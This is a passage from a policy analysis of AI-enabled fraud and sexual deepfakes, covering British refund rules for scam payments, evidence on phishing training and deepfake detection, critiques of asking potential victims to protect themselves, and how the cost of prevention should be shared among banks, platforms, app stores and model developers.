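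After several stable years, losses on international transfers from personal accounts rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. These transfers are outside the refund rules, so banks have less reason to stop them. If the rules caused the whole £39 million increase, displacement cancelled about half of the £73 million fall. The share could be lower, since overseas fraud might have grown anyway. The consumer group Which? also points to a sharp rise in fraudulent transfers between accounts at the same bank, which the refund rules do not cover either.

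The evidence on cryptocurrency is weaker. Scam payments to exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million over the same period, but they had been growing steadily since early 2023, well before the rules began. The estimate comes from only 13 firms, which handle 56% of domestic transfers. The evaluation's main total also already includes many of these payments.

There is little sign that the refund rules led fraudsters to switch to card fraud. Fraud on remote card purchases rose by £63 million between 2023 and 2025, but £52 million of that rise came in 2024, when the rules applied for less than three months.

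Whether the policy was worth its cost depends heavily on displacement. Frontier Economics estimated that banks spent an extra £44–56 million a year on prevention and administration. Fraud fell by £73 million, leaving a net benefit of £17–29 million. Adding £18 million for scams that victims had yet to report, and subtracting the £39 million rise in overseas fraud, gives a range from a £4 million loss to an £8 million gain. Frontier Economics still thinks the true result is probably positive, because fraud would otherwise have grown. The calculation also leaves out the benefit of sparing victims distress, which nobody has priced.

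### Checking the payee's name

Confirmation of Payee is a British service that compares the name a customer types with the name on the receiving account, and warns her if the names differ. It works best against criminals who divert a genuine payment. If a fraudster emails a house buyer new bank details for her solicitor, the name on the account probably won't match the solicitor's.

Checking that the payee's name matches the account does much less against a seller or investment company that was fraudulent from the start, because the customer is paying the account she means to pay. A caller with a cloned voice can also get past the check by saying the money should go to a friend and giving the money mule's real name.

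British losses have changed as one would expect if name checks work only against scams that divert a payment, including impersonation of banks and officials. The largest banks introduced the checks in 2020, when these scams accounted for more than half of APP losses. By 2025 their share was just under a quarter. Losses to these scams fell from about £220 million to £139 million over that period, while losses to fraudulent sellers, investments, romances and advance fees more than doubled, from about £200 million to £437 million.

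Name checks can't be credited with the whole fall, because banks also added warnings and ran publicity campaigns in those years. Some criminals may have switched to scams in which the name matches. That would be displacement by method, as happened with chip-and-PIN, but the growth of online shopping and investment adverts could also have produced much of the increase in these scams.

### Do refunds make customers careless?

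People who are insured against a loss may take less trouble to avoid it, which economists call moral hazard. Some customers might also invent a scam to claim a refund. The £100 excess and the exception for carelessness are partly meant to discourage this.

Frontier Economics found no evidence that customers had become less careful. Banks rejected only about 3% of claims by value for carelessness, and 0.5% because they concluded the customer was lying. Those rates are weak evidence because banks said the carelessness exception was hard to use even when they thought it applied, and a few suspected more false claims than they could prove.

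A January 2025 survey is more persuasive because it found that only 24% of consumers knew the refund rules existed. A guarantee can't lead people to take risks if they have never heard of it, though this may change as more people learn about the rules.

The argument that refunds make people careless also doesn't fit most of these scams. A mother who thinks she is paying her son's bail does not consider her chance of a refund, because she does not suspect fraud. Refunds could matter more to a shopper who risks buying a suspiciously cheap phone. Purchase scams are therefore the best place to look for carelessness, and they make up most APP cases. Purchase scams rose by 34% in 2023, 7% in 2024 and 5% in 2025, the first full year of mandatory refunds. There was no obvious jump, although better bank controls may have hidden some extra risk-taking.

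A £100 excess is also a crude way to encourage care. It is about 15% of the average purchase scam loss of £671 but only 1% of a £10,000 transfer, which is too little to affect anyone's decision. Even a full refund leaves much of the harm in place, since 85% of victims in the regulator's survey reported long-term effects.

### Should platforms share the cost?

British banks accept that victims should get refunds but object to being the only companies that pay. Their trade body, UK Finance, calls this an "asymmetry of liability" and argues that other industries profit from fraud on their services. It wants technology and telecoms companies to help fund prevention, and online marketplaces to verify their sellers. It responded to the official evaluation by saying that refunding victims "is not stopping fraud".

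The best-known evidence about those profits comes from internal Meta documents that Reuters reported on in November 2025. In them, Meta projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from adverts for scams and banned goods. It also estimated that its users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam adverts a day. Meta reportedly banned an advertiser only when its systems were at least 95% certain of fraud, and charged higher advert prices to suspected fraudsters below that threshold.

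Meta replied that the 10% figure was "rough and overly-inclusive" and had counted many legitimate adverts. It said the documents gave a selective view, the higher prices were meant to deter scammers, and user reports of scam adverts had fallen by more than half in 18 months. The $16 billion is a poor estimate of fraud revenue, because it includes revenue from adverts for other things, such as illegal gambling. But Meta has a conflict of interest whatever the exact figure, because in Britain it pays none of the refunds when an advert it accepted turns out to be a scam.

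The banks' own statistics attribute only 32% of APP losses in 2025 to online sources, although banks emphasise that 66% of cases began online. Most of those cases were small purchase scams. Telecoms accounted for 28% of losses, and the origin of another 24% was unknown. The figures rely on victims' recollections of where the scam began, which UK Finance does not check.

Banks also play a part in the fraud, because they provide the mule accounts. Before October 2024 the receiving bank generally paid nothing, and the evaluation found that firms strengthened their checks on incoming money once they became liable for half the refund. This weakens the banks' complaint that liability does not reduce fraud, but it also supports their case for extending liability to platforms, because if having to pay made receiving banks more careful, it could do the same for companies that sell adverts.

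Extending it would be difficult in practice. A bank transfer has an identifiable sender and receiver, so the loss is easy to divide. A victim of an investment scam, however, may have seen an advert on one platform, moved to a messaging app run by another company and then taken a phone call. The EU avoids part of this problem by making a platform pay only if it left fraudulent content up after being warned about it. This gives platforms a good reason to act on reports but little reason to look for unreported scams.

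Platforms could find more fraudulent adverts with the banks' help. In a trial that UK Finance describes, a major platform detected 30% more when it used shared intelligence. The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) plans to publish figures on which platforms fraudsters use. Its earlier figures comparing banks had little direct effect on how those banks behaved, so publicity alone may not change platforms' behaviour much.

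## What can potential victims do, and why do critics object to asking them?

Banks, employers and governments tell people to be careful when scammers call, regardless of who ends up paying for the fraud. Women and girls get similar advice about fake nudes, mostly to think before they post a photograph. Critics have several objections to such advice. The simplest is that it doesn't work, and they have good evidence of this for the most common kind, which asks people to spot the deception.

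### Phishing tests at UC San Diego Health

Many employers train staff to recognise phishing emails by sending them fake ones. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian et al., 2025) tested this method on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a California healthcare provider. The employer sent each person roughly one simulated phishing email a month for eight months in 2023. For about four fifths of the staff, clicking the link opened a page that identified the email as a test and gave a short lesson on avoiding the next one. For the other fifth, chosen at random, it opened a page with only an error message.

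On average, the groups that got lessons clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the untrained group, whose average rate across the ten different emails was nearly 14%. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small beside the differences between one email and another:

| Subject of the email | Untrained staff who clicked | Range across the four trained groups |
|---|---|---|
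| Outlook password | 1.6% | 1.5–2.4% |
| Account login | 3.4% | 1.0–1.3% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4–20.1% |
| Holiday policy | 31.0% | 29.9–32.0% |

The lessons cut clicks on the login email by about two thirds, but few people fell for that email even without them. The lessons made no clear difference to clicks on the holiday email. By the eighth month, 56% of all staff had clicked at least once, so someone who had passed several tests could still fail the next.

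The result was weak partly because most people ignored the lesson. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and staff completed only 24% of them. People who never clicked got no lesson. The 1.7 points therefore measure what an employer gains by running such a programme, not what a person could learn by studying hard. Among staff who received an interactive lesson, those who finished it had about 19% lower odds of clicking afterwards than those who didn't. This may be because more careful people are more likely to finish, although Ho and colleagues point out that people who finished a lesson with no interactive part showed no such improvement.

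The hospital's staff also had to take an annual security course. Those who had taken it recently clicked about as often as those who were overdue. The employer did not randomise this part, so this evidence is weaker.

An earlier experiment, *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain et al., 2021), followed 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months, with even less encouraging results. Among those offered voluntary training after a mistake, 801 clicked on two or more phishing emails, compared with 647 of those offered none. Ho and colleagues describe a smaller follow-up in which training helped slightly, but no more than an email warning staff about the consequences of failing again. This suggests that the useful part of the training may be the reminder.

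"Mindfulness" training did better in a smaller experiment by Jensen and colleagues, which *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) summarises. They taught some of 355 university students and staff to pause and think about a request before acting on it. Ten days later, this group was less likely to give away their passwords than people who had learned rules for spotting phishing or had no training. The test was short, but the result suggests that a habit of pausing may be more useful than a list of warning signs.

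### How well people recognise deepfakes

A phishing email may contain a strange address, but a good deepfake may have no visible flaw. *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026) combined 51 experiments in which 13,197 people tried to tell real faces from AI-made ones. They were right 56.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. In experiments that tried to improve people's performance, accuracy was 62.2%. Somoray, Miller and Holmes reviewed such attempts in *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection* and found mixed results. Another review, *As good as chance*, covered 56 papers.

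Stockner and colleagues covered only still pictures of faces, and the results varied widely between experiments, so 56.1% is not a good estimate for a cloned voice. A mother knows her son's voice far better than a volunteer knows a stranger's face, but the volunteers knew that some of the faces were fake, and she has no such warning.

Even the higher figure would help little in daily life. Suppose that 1,000 people each get an urgent call from a relative and that ten of the calls are fake. If people judged both real and fake calls with 62% accuracy, they would catch about six of the ten fakes but also suspect about 376 of the 990 real callers, so most people would soon stop acting on their suspicions.

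### Ringing back

A fixed procedure avoids this problem because it works even when the victim can't tell that the voice is fake. A family can agree that nobody sends money after a call until they have hung up and rung the relative's usual number, or agree on a password that a caller in trouble must give. Anyone can recognise the request for money that triggers the procedure.

The rule's weak point is that she may not follow it while she is frightened. The caller may say that the son's phone is broken, that the police have taken it, or that there is no time. A family could prepare for this by agreeing whom to ring if the relative doesn't answer. Someone might also forget the password in a real emergency. The hospital study gives reason not to expect too much of people's attention, but this rule requires much less of it than phishing training does, because people decide beforehand on one action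 for one situation. An employer can make it easier still by requiring a call-back for every change to a supplier's bank details, so that no employee has to decide whether to distrust the boss.

Ringing back helps only against impersonation, which accounts for a minority of British losses to this kind of fraud. It doesn't help someone who has put his savings into a fake investment company, because the fraudster will answer the company's phone.

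### Hiding or altering photographs

The victim of a fake nude takes no part in the offence, so she has no chance to stop and check. Any precautions she takes have to come earlier and concern her photographs.

Potential victims could treat a photograph before posting it, using software that makes changes too faint for people to see but meant to spoil an AI tool's result. They would need to do this only once for each photograph. But the changes would have to work against every tool an abuser might try, including tools released years after the photograph was posted, and the abuser could also try to remove them. Potential victims also can't treat the pictures that their friends, school or employer put online.

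Schools have turned to simpler methods. The UK Safer Internet Centre's *Schools given advice on image safety* (May 2026) described how blackmailers took pupils' photographs from a British secondary school's website, used AI to turn them into sexual images and demanded money. Analysts confirmed about 150 images of child sexual abuse and added their digital fingerprints to a blocking list. The centre said that such incidents did not yet appear widespread but that more were likely.

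Schools Week's *More schools fear blackmail over pupil images posted online* reports that schools were then advised to choose pictures that are harder to misuse, such as blurred or distant ones, and to leave out information that identifies a child. A lawyer who advises schools warned against a "sweeping removal of all imagery". By September, however, the working group behind the guidance was recommending that schools remove every identifiable picture of a pupil, according to Lucas (2026) in *Two in five heads deal with manipulated pupil images*. A school in Hampshire did so that month, according to the Alton Herald's *Liphook school removes children's photos over online safety fears* (2026).

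These measures should work fairly well against a stranger who collects faces from school websites, although he may move on to a school whose website still shows them. They do much less against a classmate, who can photograph the victim in person with a phone.

### The theory of responsibilization

The wider critique predates these tools. In *Risk, power and crime prevention*, O'Malley (1992) argued that the place and form of techniques for managing risk depend largely on the political programmes they serve, and that they don't spread simply because they are efficient. O'Malley examined situational crime prevention in that light, and used the term "prudentialism" for an arrangement in which governments expect sensible citizens to manage their own risks, for example by fitting locks and buying insurance, instead of relying on collective protection.

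Garland (1996), in *The Limits of the Sovereign State*, explained why governments might find this attractive. The 1964 British policy paper *The War Against Crime* expressed no doubt that the state could win. By the mid-1980s, after two more decades of high crime and discouraging research on prisons, probation and policing, officials regularly admitted in government documents that state agencies could not control crime alone. But protecting people from crime was one of the state's main promises, so ministers could not easily stop claiming that the state could do it.

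Garland describes two responses. One was harsher punishment, which he regards as a form of denial. The other was to adapt, partly through responsibilization, which means handing prevention to people and organisations outside the state. He connects this with situational crime prevention and related theories, whose programmes target "the conduct of potential victims" and risky situations instead of individual offenders. His later book, *The Culture of Control* (2001), places these changes in a longer history of social change and the turn against the welfare state in Britain and the United States.

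Garland's theory is descriptive, so it could be accurate even if all the resulting advice were excellent. The state's ability to prevent AI-enabled abuse is also limited, because many offenders are anonymous or abroad. And responsibilization includes firms. A government that makes banks refund fraud victims is asking someone outside the state to prevent crime, but a bank, unlike most individuals, can hire experts and spread its losses over millions of customers. The theory alone therefore doesn't show that it is wrong to ask potential victims to protect themselves. That depends on four narrower claims: that the advice is ineffective, that its burdens fall unequally, that it encourages people to blame victims, and that it excuses parties who could do more.

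### Is the advice ineffective?

Renaud, Flowerday and colleagues (2018), in *Is the Responsibilization of the Cyber Security Risk Reasonable and Judicious?*, applied the critique to computer security. They argue that governments tell citizens how to protect themselves and then leave those who don't follow the advice to face the consequences. They accept that this approach works for some risks but believe it has helped cyberattacks succeed around the world. They propose regulation instead.

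In a later article, Renaud and colleagues (2021) give two conditions under which they expect the approach to fail: people need skills the general population doesn't have, and one person's failure affects others. Recognising a cloned voice meets the first condition, but ringing a relative back does not.

Sexual deepfakes are hard to prevent even for people who know how to limit what they share online, because one yearbook photograph is enough for a nudify tool, as Ding and colleagues point out. A woman who deletes 199 of her 200 public photographs has done little to stop a man who is looking for her in particular. Most of the protection comes from removing the last one, which may be on her employer's website. If the man is a colleague or a former boyfriend, he may already have his own pictures of her.

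Other people's mistakes can also undo a potential victim's precautions. In one New Zealand survey, 68% of schools had accidentally published a picture of a pupil despite a restriction on it, and only 12% were confident they could find and remove a published picture (SunLive's *AI drives schools to rethink student photos* (2026)). The company behind the survey sells a service that finds and blurs such pictures, so it had an interest in the result. But the difficulty is plausible, since one school had 12 Instagram accounts and staff often tracked restrictions with spreadsheets or from memory.

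### Do the costs fall unequally?

Fiona Vera-Gray, a British researcher on violence against women, writes about "safety work", the precautions women take to avoid harassment by men, such as changing their route home or where they sit on a train. Much of this work goes unnoticed. When nothing happens, nobody can tell whether the precaution prevented anything, but the woman who took it has still given something up.

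Withdrawing photographs is safety work on a larger scale. Fake nudes mostly show women and girls, so it is mostly women and girls who would have to disappear from view to follow the advice. Ding and colleagues cite research showing that victims retreat from online spaces for fear of harassment. They also cite a 2024 investigation by the American Sunlight Project, an advocacy group, which found deepfakes of 26 members of the US Congress, 25 of them women, on sites that specialise in deepfakes. A politician can't campaign without showing her face, and withdrawing photographs is not much easier for an actor, a journalist or a small business owner.

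In South Korea, withdrawal extends to school graduation albums. A teachers' federation surveyed 3,537 teachers in autumn 2024, and 93.1% were worried about misuse of their album photos, including in deepfakes (The Korea Times' *Nine in 10 teachers fear deepfake abuse from graduation album photos* (2024)). Among homeroom teachers, 20.4% were opting out of the album, and 45.5% of all the teachers surveyed said more pupils were asking to be left out. Worried teachers may have been more likely to answer, so these figures could be too high for the profession as a whole.

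By the following April, some schools were dropping yearbooks, according to the Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korean schools are abandoning yearbooks as fears over deepfakes, digital crimes grow* (2025). One primary school expected to go without one for the first time since it opened in the 1960s. A middle school in Seoul would produce one only if at least 70–80% of pupils agreed, and fewer than half had. Reported deepfake crimes in the country had risen from 423 in 2023 to 1,384 in 2024, and 46% of the victims were teenagers, so schools had reason to worry. But dropping the yearbook took it away from pupils who had done nothing wrong, and it didn't prevent a boy from taking a classmate's picture himself.

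The precautions against fraud are much less demanding. Ringing a relative back takes a few minutes and doesn't require anyone to give up a job or a public role. It is harder for someone who has dementia or has nobody to ring. Constant suspicion also does harm, and Renaud and colleagues cite research linking responsibilization to anxiety, guilt and hyper-vigilance.

### Does it invite blame?

Once people have heard that a precaution exists, they may ask a victim why she didn't take it. The criminologist Cassandra Cross has documented how readily people see fraud victims as greedy or gullible, even though a professional criminal set out to deceive them. In *Contemplating Blame in Cyber Security*, Renaud, Musarurwa and Zimmermann describe a similar tendency to look for someone to blame after a security breach, even when technical weaknesses contributed to it.

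Being blamed can cost a fraud victim money. Clicking past a warning may count against a British customer if her bank invokes the carelessness exception to the refund rules. The detection experiments suggest that failing to recognise a good fake should never count as carelessness, because most people would fail too.

A woman in a sexual deepfake made no comparable mistake, since she only let a picture of herself appear somewhere, as almost everyone does. People can blame her only if they come to see that as a risk she chose to take, and advice to remove photographs could encourage them to see it that way. A Korean teacher who stays in the album when a fifth of her colleagues have left it may be told that she knew the danger. Such reactions may also make victims slower to tell anyone, which gives the image more time to spread.

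### Does it excuse those who could do more?

In *When Data Breaches Happen, Where Does the Buck Stop?*, Das Chowdhury, Renaud and Rashid (2024) looked at what organisations do after criminals steal their customers' data. They conclude that the burden falls on the customers rather than the organisation. Yet Renaud, Orgeron and colleagues note in *Cyber Security Responsibilization* that individuals rarely have access to expert training or funding, and may not even realise they are at risk.

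In a clear case of shifting responsibility, a primary school in Daejeon, South Korea, asked parents in a yearbook survey whether they agreed not to hold it legally responsible if someone misused the pictures in a deepfake. The school's worry is understandable, because it can't control nudify tools any more than parents can. But it chooses which pictures to print and how to distribute them, and a parent who signs has less power over both.

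The claim that advice to the public excuses technology companies from responsibility is harder to support. Britain advised schools to limit their pictures of pupils in the same year that it made supplying a nudification tool a crime. The Internet Watch Foundation's *New guidance for parents and carers* (2026), written with the National Crime Agency, came with a demand that technology companies make their models safe before releasing them. In these cases the advice did not replace action against suppliers. The danger is greater when a government offers only advice, as Renaud and colleagues complained in 2018.

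### Replies to the critics

Defenders of the advice can accept much of this and still think it worth giving. A precaution that takes almost no effort can be worthwhile even if it doesn't stop most abuse, and keeping it from people wouldn't help them. A school that photographs its science class from behind can still show what goes on there, while giving a blackmailer less material to misuse. Someone who receives a threat can use StopNCII, or Report Remove if they are under 18, to help block an image before it spreads.

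People may also want control over their own safety, regardless of who should be protecting them. In *Why We Opt Our Kids Out of Online Photos*, Furze (2026), a parent and former school leader in Australia, writes about the decision to keep three young children out of online photographs. Kerry Smith, who runs the Internet Watch Foundation, said of parents, "We want to give them back that power." She added that the charity was not telling them to stop sharing pictures with people they love and trust.

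This is a good argument for letting families opt out, but a weaker one for abolishing the yearbook, which takes a choice away from everyone who wanted to be in it. Opting out also gives families control only if the school respects it, and many of the New Zealand schools had not. Even the remedy there intrudes on privacy, because the service looks for restricted pupils by comparing digital fingerprints of their pictures with everything the school has published.

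The last reply is that advising someone doesn't blame them. If a neighbour warns you that the pavement is icy, it isn't your fault when you fall. The National Crime Agency urged parents to reassure a child whose picture someone misuses "that they are not to blame". The reply is right about what advice means, but critics are mostly worried about how other people use it afterwards. Following advice becomes a condition of protection if someone who ignored it loses the refund, police investigation or help with removal that anyone else would get, as a bank customer can lose a refund under the carelessness exception.

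### Which objections survive?

For fraud, critics are right that telling people to spot fakes is ineffective, but there is no good reason to extend that claim to ringing back. A bank or a charity with thirty seconds of someone's attention should use it to explain how to ring back, and leave out the signs of a deepfake. Ringing back takes too little effort for the objection about inequality to matter much, so long as banks make allowances for people who can't manage it. The objection about blame still applies, because a customer can lose her refund for carelessness. The objection about excuses is weaker in Britain than it used to be, since banks have to refund most eligible victims, but it still applies to the platforms that carried the scammer's advert.

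All four objections are stronger for sexual deepfakes. Hiding photographs offers some protection from strangers who collect them in bulk, but very little from people the victim knows. The objection about unequal burdens is the strongest, because better advice can't remove it. Hiding a woman's photographs protects her only by keeping other people from seeing them, and being seen is often why she posted them. Advice about privacy settings and school websites is still worth giving to people who want it. But a developer that stops its model from undressing people in photographs also protects those who never heard the advice or couldn't follow it.

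## How should the burden be divided fairly?

Developers can often protect more people than advice can, but that doesn't settle how much of the work they should have to do. In *Shifting and Sharing Responsibility for Public Safety Problems*, a guide for American police, Scott and Goldstein (2005) write that few firm rules determine who must deal with a given crime problem. Responsibility for shop theft, for example, could plausibly fall on the police, the shop, its customers or its insurer. In practice, much depends on who has the skill, knowledge, authority and resources to act. It also depends on who has enough political power to refuse, though such power can't justify the way the burden is divided.

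### Five principles

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) for placing the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. He aimed to minimise the combined cost of accidents and their prevention, but treated justice as a separate constraint. Under this principle, a petrol station should clearly bear the cost when drivers fill up and leave without paying, because it can demand payment in advance for much less than it costs to send an officer after each driver. Some American police forces refuse to respond to stations that have many of these thefts but won't install a prepayment system.

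A second principle is that whoever contributes to a harm should pay for it. In Halton, Ontario, a large dance club was the source of chronic drunken disorder, including several full-scale riots. Police successfully lobbied to change the licensing law so that the club had to pay for the excessive police time it used.

A company that profits from abuse can have an obligation even if it was not at fault. If a platform runs an advert for a fake investment, it is hard to see why the platform should keep the fee, even if it could not have recognised the scam. San Francisco's city attorney relied partly on this principle when he complained that Apple and Google took a cut from nudify apps.

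Others start with who is best able to prevent the crime. *Partners against Crime*, a report by the British think tank IPPR, says companies are often best placed to reduce opportunities for crime against their own products and services. A party can be well placed to prevent a crime without having caused it or gained from it. Police in Charlotte, North Carolina, found that robbers were targeting recent Mexican immigrants, who carried cash because they distrusted American banks. The police asked the Mexican consulate and local banks to persuade immigrants to open accounts, because immigrants were more likely to listen to them than to the police.

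Finally, a party that knows about abuse and carries on has less excuse than one that doesn't know. Police in Oakland told the motel company's executives about the drug dealing and prostitution, asked for improvements and warned of legal action before they sued, so the company could not plead ignorance. But a rule based only on knowledge rewards companies for not looking for abuse. Making platforms pay for scams only after a warning has this weakness.

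### Charging firms for crime as if it were pollution

*Crime as pollution* (Farrell and Roman, 2006) combines contribution and cost in a proposal for market-based incentives. A factory that pollutes a river imposes a cost on people downstream, which economists call an externality. A company that sells a product that makes crime easy does something similar. Roman and Farrell's earlier essay, *Cost-Benefit Analysis for Crime Prevention*, points out that for many years carmakers saved money by leaving out security features, and the public bore the cost of the resulting thefts. It suggests adapting economist Arthur Pigou's tax, which charges producers for the harm they impose on others and so makes prevention the cheaper choice.

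Suppose people use a photo app to make 1,000 sexual fakes a year, and a government values the harm of each at $500. A filter that stops 80% of them would cost the company $50,000 a year. Without a tax, the company saves $50,000 by leaving the filter out. With a tax of $500 per fake, it would pay $500,000 a year without the filter and $150,000 with it ($50,000 for the filter and $100,000 in tax on the 200 remaining fakes).

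Roman and Farrell also recommend working out in advance how much crime a measure must prevent to cover its cost:

Break-even reduction = cost of the measure ÷ (number of offences × harm per offence)

To break even, the filter would have to block $50,000 ÷ (1,000 × $500), or 10%, of the fakes. If half the blocked users made their fakes elsewhere, it would have to block 20%. The $500 harm figure is invented, and any real one would be controversial, but the calculation shows when a control is so cheap that the exact figure hardly matters.

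The comparison with pollution suits nudify tools better than cars in one respect, because the victim of a nudify tool is not its customer. Carmakers fitted door locks without any law requiring them, because buyers don't want their cars stolen. A nudify tool's customers want the images that a filter would block, so competition for customers gives the company a reason to leave the filter out.

The comparison also has serious problems. An inspector can measure a factory's emissions, but most fakes stay hidden, and a company that searched for them honestly would pay more tax than one that didn't. A tax could also imply that abuse is acceptable at a price. Roman and Farrell raise the possibility of tradable permits, under which a government might allow each phone maker a certain number of thefts and let it sell any unused allowance. This would be grotesque for sexual deepfakes, because nobody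 should be able to buy an allowance to abuse women.

Lynch, Barrett and colleagues (2015) argue in *Crime as Pollution* that the concept is misleading and could reproduce the racial and class inequalities found in pollution control. They are writing about street crime, but a tax on AI services could have a similar effect if companies responded by turning away groups of users they considered risky.

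Burglar alarms provide a small test of whether it works better to charge for a problem or to require a precaution against it. Well over 90% of alarm calls to American police are false, and many cities charge fees that rise with each false alarm. Salt Lake City instead required alarm companies to investigate before calling the police. This nearly eliminated police responses to false alarms, and Scott and Goldstein report that fees had reduced them by less. Burglary did not appear to get worse. This is only one city, and a false alarm is a nuisance rather than a crime, but when the right precaution is obvious, requiring it may work better than charging those who don't take it.

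### From persuasion to legal compulsion

Deciding who should act doesn't make them do it. Scott and Goldstein list ten ways for police to shift or share responsibility, ordered roughly from least to most coercive. Governments, charities and journalists have already used most of them against AI-enabled abuse.

| Method | An example from AI-enabled abuse |
|---|---|
| Educate the party about its responsibility | The FTC reminds platforms of their duty to remove images. |
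| Make an informal request | A publication sends Hugging Face the addresses of deepfake models. |
| Make a confrontational request | 47 attorneys general write to payment companies. |
| Bring in an existing organisation | Analysts put fakes of British pupils on a blocking list. |
| Press for a new organisation | A charity sets up StopNCII to share hashes. |
| Shame the party in public | A watchdog publishes its tests of the app stores. |
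| Withdraw police services | None |
| Charge fees for police services | None |
| Press for legislation | Minnesota bans nudify services. |
| Sue | San Francisco sues 16 undressing websites. |

Milder methods can be enough if the evidence is good. Police in Delta, British Columbia, wanted the owner of a disorderly video arcade to improve its design and management. They recruited criminology students to compare the arcade with others nearby, and the local media reported the unflattering results. The owner gave in, the council set minimum standards for every arcade, and calls to the police fell substantially. The owner later advertised the arcade as safe.

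Scott and Goldstein say that before police apply pressure, they should document the size of the problem, identify the conditions that contribute to it and connect those conditions to the party they want to act. Police should also consider the consequences of doing nothing and whether their request is reasonable. Outsiders have met these requirements for the app stores by finding the apps and showing what they do. It is much harder to connect the problem to the developer of an open-weight model, because most nudify operators don't say which model they use.

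Withdrawing police services needs particular care. Scott and Goldstein warn that it could close a struggling shop that a poor neighbourhood needs. Police who refused to help a woman because she had left her photographs online would be punishing her for living normally.

### What can we ask of people who have done nothing wrong?

Situational prevention nearly always burdens some innocent people, whether potential victims, lawful users or shopkeepers. Marcus Felson and Ronald Clarke defended this in 1997, arguing that people can take responsibility for routine precautions without taking any blame for crime. A driver who forgets to lock her car has as much right not to have it stolen as one who remembers.

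Holmen (2024), in *Situational Crime Prevention, Advice Giving, and Victim-Blaming*, accepts part of that defence but thinks it depends on what people are advised to do. In one of Holmen's examples, shopkeepers keep displaying their most expensive goods within easy reach of thieves, and the town tells them to stop wasting police time. That demand is reasonable because moving the goods is a small burden. It is unreasonable to expect women to stay out of public places to avoid assault, partly because it is unfair, a point for which Holmen cites the philosophers Antony Duff and Sandra Marshall.

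Holmen rejects the alternative of calling a precaution reasonable whenever most people in the same position take it. South Korea's school albums show the problem with that test. A teacher who kept her picture in the album would count as careless once enough of her colleagues had removed theirs. As more women withdrew from public view, a court or a bank could demand more precautions of the rest.

Duff and Marshall (2000), in *Benefits, Burdens and Responsibilities*, also considered the burden on everyone else. In Holmen's summary, they worry that many situational measures are disrespectful because they show distrust of other citizens. Identity checks on an AI service are open to this objection, since they treat each user as a possible abuser. A model that refuses to undress anyone in a photograph is less open to it, because it applies the same rule to all users without identifying them.

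Another dispute is whether asking victims or companies to do more makes offenders less responsible. The philosopher John Kleinig distinguished two views of responsibility. On the "hydraulic" view, the total amount is fixed, so giving one party more leaves less for the others. On the "accordion" view, more people can be responsible without anyone becoming less so. Holmen defends the accordion view with a case in which three people each stab a man once and only the three wounds together kill him. Each attacker seems as responsible as a lone killer, whose success also depends on things outside his control, such as the sharpness of the knife.

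This argument is persuasive about blame. An app store can be at fault for selling a nudify app without making the man who used it any less guilty. But the argument doesn't work for financial losses. If a voice-clone scam takes £10,000 from a family, the loss is the same however many companies are at fault, and any refund from a telecoms company reduces what the bank has to pay. A company therefore can't use the offender's guilt as an excuse for not preventing abuse, but it can reasonably ask who else should share the cost.

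*Ethics and Situational Crime Prevention* (Petersen, 2025), a book by a philosopher, starts from the point that an effective measure can still be wrong. It might harm more people than it benefits, or it might violate a right, such as the right to move freely. The second objection can apply without the first. For example, removing every woman's photograph from the internet would be wrong even if it prevented more suffering than it caused. The book also examines a device that controls a car's speed. Like an AI model's refusal, the device restricts every user in order to stop some of them. However, it is much easier to imagine an emergency in which a driver needs to speed than one in which somebody needs a fake nude of a colleague.

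### One fake nude and five parties

Suppose a man uses a phone app to make a fake nude of a colleague. The app uses an open-weight image model that someone fine-tuned to undress people. The app's operator downloaded the fine-tuned version from a model-sharing site, built the app with it, and sells the app through an app store. The table applies the five principles to everyone involved except the man, whose guilt is not in doubt.

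| Principle | Open-weight developer | Model-sharing site | App's operator | App store | Woman depicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest cost | Low before release, prohibitive after | Low if the file's purpose is obvious | Very low: stop offering it | Low: test and remove the app | High, for little protection |
| Contribution | Real but indirect | Supplied the undressing version | Direct | Supplied the app | None |
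| Profit | Often none from this use | Usually little | All the sales, less commission | Commission | None |
| Ability to act | Considerable before release, almost none after | Can remove the file but not copies | Complete | Can remove the app from sale | Almost none |
| Knowledge | Knows that such abuse is likely | Can see the file and its description | Can see every request | Can find out by testing | None until she learns of the image |

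Under all five principles, the operator should carry the heaviest burden and the woman the lightest. Most of the disagreement is about the other parties.

The operator is often the hardest party to reach. If nobody else has a duty to act, the woman bears the whole harm, an outcome none of the principles supports. This is a strong reason to put a duty on the app store, which is less to blame than the operator but earns money from the app, can test it cheaply and is much easier to fine.

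The model-sharing site's duty depends more on the file. A model whose description promises to undress people is almost as easy to judge as the app. A general image model with a vague name is harder to judge, and the site may earn nothing from either. It therefore seems fair to require the site to check for obvious cases and act on reports, but not to make it pay for every misuse of the files it hosts.

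### The conflict over the open-weight developer

Contribution and profit suggest different shares of the burden for the developer. The app might not exist without the developer's model, yet the developer may have given the model away and earned nothing from the app. After the release, a second party chose to fine-tune the model for undressing people, and a third chose to sell the result.

What developers know about abuse is now a stronger reason to give them more of the burden than it used to be. A company releasing an image model at the end of 2026 can't say, as it could have in early 2022, that it doesn't know how widely people will abuse it, although it still can't know which users will.

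The answers on cost and ability depend on timing, because a developer loses nearly all control once it publishes the weights. Even before release, it could object that a filter is a waste of money while offenders can still use older, unfiltered models, as they did after Stable Diffusion 2.0 was released. This objection has some force for still images but less for a new kind of tool, because the first developer to release one without safeguards gives offenders an alternative that makes every other developer's safeguards less useful.

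One proposal is to charge developers for all the harm their models do. Economists would expect this to make developers more careful before release, even though they can do nothing after it. But a developer that gives a model away also creates benefits it isn't paid for. Suppose that a release earns the developer $1 million, brings the public $10 million in other benefits and does $2 million of harm. If the developer had to pay for all the harm, releasing the model would lose it $1 million, so it would keep the model private and society would be $9 million worse off. Requiring only a $300,000 filter that halved the harm would be well worth it, and the developer would still release the model.

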